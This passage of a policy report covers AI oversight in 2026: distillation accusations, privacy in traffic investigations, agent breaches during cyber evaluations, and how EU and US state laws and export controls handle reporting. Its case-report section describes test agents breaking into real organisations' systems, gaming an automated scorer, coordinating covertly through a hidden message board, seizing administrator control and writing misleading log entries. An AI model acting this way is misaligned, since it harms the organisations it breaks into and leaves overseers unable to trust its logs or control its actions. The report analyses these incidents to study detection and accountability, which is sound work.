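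The accused laboratories have mostly stayed silent. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to reports of the June letter. China's embassy in the United States dismissed the White House's accusation as "pure slander".

In July Moonshot denied one claim, that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and told Chinese media that changes to the model's architecture explained the improvement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not yet say whether Moonshot had copied his company's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The denial and the later accusations could both be accurate, because OpenAI described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning that did not necessarily succeed, and people at Moonshot could have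 collected material that contributed little to K3.

When Elon Musk overstated the capacity of Colossus 2, analysts could refute him with satellite images that he didn't control. Outsiders have no comparable way to check claims based on account records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the activity to Moonshot. Anthropic describes the types of evidence it used, but outsiders can't examine the underlying records. An independent auditor could check how many attributions are supported in a random sample of the attributed accounts. Neither company has announced such an audit.

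Some evidence from outside the companies supports the allegations. In early July, researchers with no stake in the dispute extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but could not repeat it after the companies responded. Their result makes the alleged copying plausible but does not show who did it. Two rival companies also accused Moonshot separately. Unlike Anthropic's list, the joint advisory's includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so the agencies probably drew on other information as well. But AI companies supply the authorities with intelligence on distillation, and the advisory may rest largely on their reports.

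Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusations. The accused companies are its competitors, and in its February disclosure it argued that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. But the accusations may also work against its interests. Osmonbekov notes that the dispute with Alibaba, coming before Anthropic's planned sale of shares, raises the question of how well the company can defend its lead. A company seeking investors has little reason to invent a story about how easily others copy its product. It has more freedom to choose which periods to count and to call every exchange part of an "attack".

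### The people in the traffic

A compute provider can usually monitor its customers without seeing their data, but a model's developer has to process its customers' data to provide the service, and investigating distillation can involve reading it. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company information belonging to hundreds of people in requests that came through Chinese laboratories. Many of these people thought they were using a different company's model.

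Some of what Anthropic saw was extremely sensitive. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. That person had no contract with anyone involved. Another request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is right, the laboratories that forwarded the requests were the first to breach privacy. Anthropic's investigators then examined the material, and the company published descriptions of some of it.

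Customers can limit this exposure through "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not store their requests. The covert biology platform used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Anthropic has concluded that it can't offer advanced biological capabilities safely without retaining some data and verifying who its users are. Retaining that data would also deny full zero data retention to pharmaceutical companies that have valuable secrets and no bad intentions.

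Developers could reduce the intrusion by checking payments, timing and network addresses first, and reading prompts only when those give grounds for suspicion. Heim and colleagues similarly propose that compute providers keep records and release them only under legal authority such as a warrant. But developers already hold the prompts, so they would decide for themselves whether the grounds were good enough, without needing outside approval.

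## Case reports: how long it took to detect, report and act in 2026

A developer can see even more of what its own AI agents do than of what its customers do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. Developers store a transcript of each run, which can include the model's written reasoning. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training or testing broke into other organisations' systems, which none of the companies intended. One victim noticed within about two days. In the other three cases below, the developer or its contractor took between one and four months to notice.

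| Event | Who noticed | Delay to detection | Delay to report | Action taken | Law or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI, searching old records | At most 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency, 43 to the public | Agency took the portal offline | OpenAI's choice |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it later | About 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | 3 days to the public; OpenAI told the victim the same day | Victim cut off access; OpenAI stopped the runs | Choice, as far as is known |
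| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | Anthropic, searching old records | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days to victims, 6 to the public | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations | Anthropic's choice |
| Three companies, May (Google) | Irregular, a testing contractor | About 2–3 months | 7–8 weeks from Google learning of it to public confirmation | Google and Irregular changed the tests | Choice to tell victims; press questions prompted the confirmation |

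The Medicare figures are limits because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier. OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the access on Australian time, or 84 days counting from 18 June, the American date of the access.

### One discovery led to the others

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found the intrusion with an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. From more than 17,000 recorded events, it could tell that AI agents were responsible, but it did not know which model they ran on.

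OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old test runs for similar behaviour, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the announcement as the reason. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers, told Google about the May breaches in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it started because of the Hugging Face attack. The four detections were therefore not independent. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other three cases might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

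Much of the evidence had been stored from the start. In the most serious of Anthropic's three incidents, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look.

The search had to find six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A live monitor that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless runs would have produced about 4,200 false alarms alongside those six. At 0.1%, it would have produced about 141, few enough for people to read. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

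### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's live monitoring produced warnings before the attack, which the company's August technical report describes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using a message board there too. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

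A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. This time the responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

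The June alert came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had completed the first three steps from signal to consequence by measuring something odd, working out what it was and identifying the test responsible. The process then failed at passing the information to the right people and deciding what to do.

OpenAI's live monitoring never flagged the attack on Hugging Face, and attributing it took records from both companies. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert that started the investigation came on 19 July and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the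 name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI systems check agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had by then refined its search for this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert might also have achieved little, because in June the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. A new response rule seems more relevant to that failure. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

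### What the logs showed afterwards

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records, and they spent six days at its offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

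The activity was far larger than the June alert had revealed. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work and sent around a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

The transcripts also contained evidence of the agents' motives, which no network alert could have provided. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online. Both accounts describe attempts to cheat, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address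 the difference.

The researchers checked how complete the records were by taking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. This is a good test, but it can't detect messages missing from the copy of the board.

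The records were not entirely trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made some entries misrepresent what it had done. Every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. METR found no agent that had deleted its logs, but could not rule it out, partly because agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That could be consistent with METR's finding of misleading entries if the system stored those entries exactly as the agents wrote them.

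Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says these agents made errors that took some time to catch, and that it might not have noticed if they had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what individual agents were thinking.

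The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they had only about 285 transcripts until their third visit. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that when drafting the report it took into account the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

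The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the conduct of OpenAI's own investigation. METR therefore did not examine why staff let the tests continue in June and July, and the only account of those decisions comes from OpenAI. METR has separately proposed broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to training and assess the developer's planned remedies. METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

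### Telling the victims

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it found the connection, but waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough".

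The size of the review may explain part of the delay. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified over 100 organisations. But a company can warn one victim before it finishes such a review. Anthropic sent its warnings three days after identifying its incidents, though at that point it still could not reach one of the three organisations.

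Australia's government then took more than five days to act on OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the minister responsible tabled on 23 November. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at it almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

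The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. By then, the agency's head of cybersecurity had told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

The case is easier to excuse because the portal held aggregate statistics, officials rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. But a more serious breach would have gone through the same reporting process, and nobody could be sure how serious this one was until somebody had investigated.

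Google told the three affected companies and the US authorities, but decided not to tell the public. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the break-ins caused no harm and its Gemini model stopped once it had identified the systems as real. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties have invited researchers to do this. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

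### Stopping the runs

Developers could act quickly once they decided to. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. As with account bans, neither company needed anyone's permission.

OpenAI took longer to stop all use of the models. On 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family. If a developer can overlook a running version of its own model during an emergency, an outside authority would need a way to check that a shutdown order had been carried out in full.

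Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary that does not carry the OECD's official view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. In each of these cases, the company chose when to stop and could choose when to resume.

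Hugging Face filed a criminal complaint against an unknown attacker, which turned out to be OpenAI testing its own models. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". When The Record published *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

### Australia's inquiries

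Australia's government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and started a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Two parliamentary inquiries also examined the matter. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres wrote to Altman and Amodei asking them to appear. A joint parliamentary committee questioned the companies in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend that hearing and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

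At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, which the government was considering. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that his company knew of no cases involving Australian government websites, but the committee had little means of checking this.

At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. By late November it was preparing dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Its most direct action had been to switch off its own portal, which protected the data but did not affect the agents.

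### Why these cases give no detection rate

A detection rate requires a count of all incidents, including undetected ones. The four cases here leave out even some disclosed incidents. Meta has reported a similar one, and OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken into RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May.

Among the victims in the four cases, Hugging Face noticed, the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, and Services Australia apparently hadn't either. But one in four is a poor estimate of how often victims notice, because the cases would not include an organisation that detected a break-in but never learned that an AI agent was behind it. They would also not include a victim that noticed nothing if the developer never searched its own records.

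The average delay among known cases is also likely to be too short, because some cases are undisclosed or undetected. Google's breaches would probably have remained private without a newspaper's questions, and a developer that applies Google's standard may not be disclosing other harmless incidents. An agent may have broken into a system in early 2026 without anyone having found out yet. Its delay would already be longer than most of those in the table, but it is missing from the average.

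OpenAI's notifications could support a better estimate. Suppose that its review found 100 break-ins, that victims independently noticed 20, and that 10 appeared on both lists. The review would have caught half of the incidents that victims noticed. If it caught half of all incidents, the total would be

100 × 20 ÷ 10 = 200.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the two searches are independent. Conspicuous break-ins would be more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimated total too low. The method also requires victims to report what they noticed before the developer tells them what it found.

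## AI laws: what must be reported and what authorities may do

In the incidents of 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Laws in the European Union and three US states limit that choice or soon will. All four laws put the duty to report on the company that develops a model, so a cloud company that notices a customer training one does not have to report it.

### The executive order of 2023

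The United States briefly had a plan that included cloud companies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to set up several reporting duties:

- Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.
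- Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power.
- US cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to supply the same information.

To comply with the duty on cloud companies, a provider would have needed to know that a customer was training a model and roughly how much compute the job used. That amounts to workload classification, although the order didn't use the term. But the order only instructed the Secretary to propose regulations imposing this duty, so it did not itself bind any cloud company.

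The order's provisional definition also left a large gap. It covered a foreign customer's run only if the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations *and* took place on a cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. A provider would therefore have had nothing to report if a foreign customer used the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier arithmetic. This part of the order did not cover American customers.

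President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before a lasting reporting system existed. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses some of the same issues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order's cybersecurity provisions aim to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models without requiring licences. The states have kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models, but they have no lower threshold for biological models and do not require clusters to be reported.

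### Who has to report now

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

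The state laws share most of their definitions. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later refinement, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by treating refinement as a separate job. The definition does not mention distillation, and a small model trained on a larger model's outputs would probably fall outside it.

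A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois also require them to register by filing a disclosure statement.

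The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Developers of such models have extra duties, although they can argue that their model is an exception.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Reaching the threshold, or knowing that a model will | 2 weeks | European Commission | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes, have it restricted or recalled, fine |
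| EU AI Act | The same developers | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general can seek fines |
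| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | In advance, renewed every 2 years | The same office | Penalties for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Attorney general can seek fines |
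| Illinois SB 315, registration from 2027 and audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | In advance, renewed every year | Emergency management agency | Daily fines for not registering; access to audit reports |

The reports that the state laws require within 24 hours go to the authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police. None of the three state laws creates a power to enter a data centre, test a model or halt a training run.

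The maximum fines also differ. In the EU, they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times New York's limit for a first violation. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed has the same limits as New York (Illinois General Assembly).

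These state fines apply only to large developers. New York would still require a start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the section on fines would not apply if the start-up failed to report them. This is strange for a law about catastrophic risk, because a company can raise enough money to train a dangerous model before it has $500 million in sales.

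### What counts as an incident

The short deadlines in the state laws apply to a narrow set of events. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
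- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody, such as the one at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, would probably have to qualify under the last of these, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property and infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights.

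The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Several developers discovered their 2026 incidents by searching old records, and for a developer that had not searched, the deadline would not have started.

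The state laws partly deal with this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so a company that promised live monitoring and then switched it off could face a fine, but one that promised very little would find it easier to comply.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the AI Act against their developers since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Office's main powers as requesting technical documents, running evaluations, demanding corrective steps and issuing fines. The Act arranges these powers roughly in order of severity.

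Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. An evaluation can include access to the model's source code.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine the developer, including for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. The Commission acts through the developer at every stage and cannot shut a model down itself, so a recall would work only if the developer feared the fine or the loss of the European market enough to obey.

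The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

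It is less clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". When a "simple" request concerns an AI system under the AI Office's supervision, rather than the underlying model, a company may decline to answer and risks a fine only if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. Article 101 makes no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored one of the August letters would be taking a considerable risk.

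By mid-September the Commission was linking its requests to the escaped agents. The requests may have been those from August or new ones. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models without relying on developers' statements, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

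The Commission's questioning continued into late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall under the new powers. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so the lack of penalties is only weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. It also means nobody knows yet whether a large American developer would comply with a recall.

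### Testing the laws on an undeclared run

Suppose that a cloud company rents 30,000 H100s to a new customer for 120 days. Power and network readings look like a single large training run. At the training speed used in the earlier examples, the total is

30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is above every threshold in the table. The customer has not reported the run to any authority, and the cloud company's engineers noticed it in the second week.

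*Under the 2023 order*, the customer would have had to report the run. The cloud company probably would not have had to, even under the planned regulations and with a foreign customer, because 30,000 H100s perform fewer than 10²⁰ operations a second. Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop the run.

*Under the AI Act*, the customer must notify the Commission if it intends to put the model on the European market. The run passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about ten days, but the two-week notification period may start earlier, since a customer that books 30,000 chips for 120 days presumably knows that it will pass the threshold. The Act may not apply if the customer never offers the model in the EU.

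The cloud company has no duty to tell anyone. If it alerted the AI Office, the Commission could demand information from the customer and eventually keep the model off the European market. But Article 93 concerns a model's availability and does not let the Commission order a cloud company to halt a job.

Under SB 53, a cloud customer does not have to give notice when starting a large training run. Before releasing the model, the customer would have to publish a transparency report, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as a summary of the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. Until then, the run would remain undisclosed unless something went wrong. The cloud company would have nothing to report, and California's officials would have no power to intervene.

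Under the RAISE Act, whether a customer's unregistered training run is a violation depends on the customer's size and where it does the work. A large developer may not develop a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. A customer with revenue above $500 million would therefore break the law if it did any of the work there without one. A start-up would not need a statement. Even a company that filed one would reveal little, because the statement covers its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and does not have to list training runs or the compute they used.

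Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is similar and also makes registration a condition of developing a frontier model in the state. The Senate's version sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for not registering, or $120,000 over the whole 120-day run. Renting the chips would cost about $173 million at $2 per chip per hour. The attorney general might be able to seek a further fine of up to $1 million, but the total penalty would still be a minor expense for anyone with a strong reason to stay hidden.

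So none of these laws would require the cloud company to report the run or allow any authority to halt it. The company could still close the account under its contract. The police could use their ordinary powers if they suspected a crime, but none of these laws makes it a crime to train a large model. Export controls might apply if the customer was foreign.

The cloud company's engineers would also be in a weak position. The Illinois Senate's version protects only whistleblowers who work for a frontier developer and whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 also protects employees, but the RAISE Act does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York and Illinois must both let the public report critical safety incidents, but an undeclared run is not one. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose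 whether to review those from the public.

None of the four laws requires a compute provider to classify workloads. They cover a cloud company only if it develops its own models, as Google does, and its duties then concern those models, not its customers'. The New York and Illinois laws also don't prescribe a method for counting operations. The detectors researchers tested in 2026 would therefore give a provider information that these laws don't require it to collect, keep or pass on.

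A duty like the one planned in 2023 would fill much of this gap if it also covered domestic customers and applied regardless of cluster size. It would also require providers to watch all their large customers closely, and they would sometimes report innocent ones. But a duty to report the number of chips and the rental period would require only billing records, and it would have caught the run in this example.

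### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

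The accord and SB 315 both involve outside auditors. A large developer that refuses an audit in Illinois in 2028 will be breaking the law, and the attorney general could seek a fine, whereas one that drops its auditor under the accord will face criticism and perhaps the president's anger. But the accord applies nationally, and the companies could start immediately.

It would not help with the undeclared run. Three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) did not sign, and a secretive new customer would not have signed either.

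### The case for disclosure, and the problem of self-reporting

Supporters of the state laws have good reasons for starting with disclosure. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's text, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. A legal duty makes the documents easier to compare and binds companies that would otherwise publish nothing. Prompt incident reports also let the government watch for dangerous new capabilities, according to the findings.

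Disclosure also lets a government act before it knows enough to write detailed technical rules. A safety test written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. The state laws instead have each large developer set out its own methods in a published framework and update them at least once a year. An attorney general can then take a developer to court for breaking the voluntary promises in its framework, or for making a materially false statement about following it, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

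Nearly all the information comes from the company under supervision, which is a weakness. The developer decides which risks to assess, how to measure them and whether an event counts as an incident. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states, so outsiders can't check them. New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028, but there are so few large developers that these may be uninformative or easy to trace to a company.

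Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed report of a security flaw could help attackers. But it leaves the regulator as the only outside check, and the regulator has no power to inspect. If a developer reported no incidents for a year, the office in New York would find it hard to tell whether none had occurred or the developer had not looked for them.

Illinois requires an annual audit of developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying solely on developers' own documents to independent verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This is stronger than the access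 METR had at OpenAI, which agreed to the visit and set its limits.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It may require the auditor to work on its premises, may restrict note-taking and copying, and may redact the report before state officials see it. The audit covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine compliance with it mainly through the developer's own promises about handling incidents. Because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass.

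Despite these limits, the audits should make it riskier for a known developer to mislead the state. They cannot help with a company that has never registered, because it would not have hired an auditor.

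## Export controls: customer checks backed by licences

None of the AI laws requires a cloud company to report a customer's training run, but a US export rule now pushes data centres abroad to find out who their customers are. US export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), and China is the main target.

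### From selling chips to renting them out

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to Chinese companies outside China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

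Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced chips, as data centres there supplied computing power to China. BIS guidance had suggested that this was legal. The guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), put computing services outside the export rules because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology".

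President Biden's 2023 executive order called for regulation of cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that included know-your-customer checks on foreign customers. The rule would have given the government information without requiring a licence for each large rental. The department had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order a year later.

The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and instead published a warning to exporters. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the warning makes supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese companies a "red flag" for possible military use. A red flag obliges an exporter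 to look more closely, but it is not a general ban on renting access to chips.

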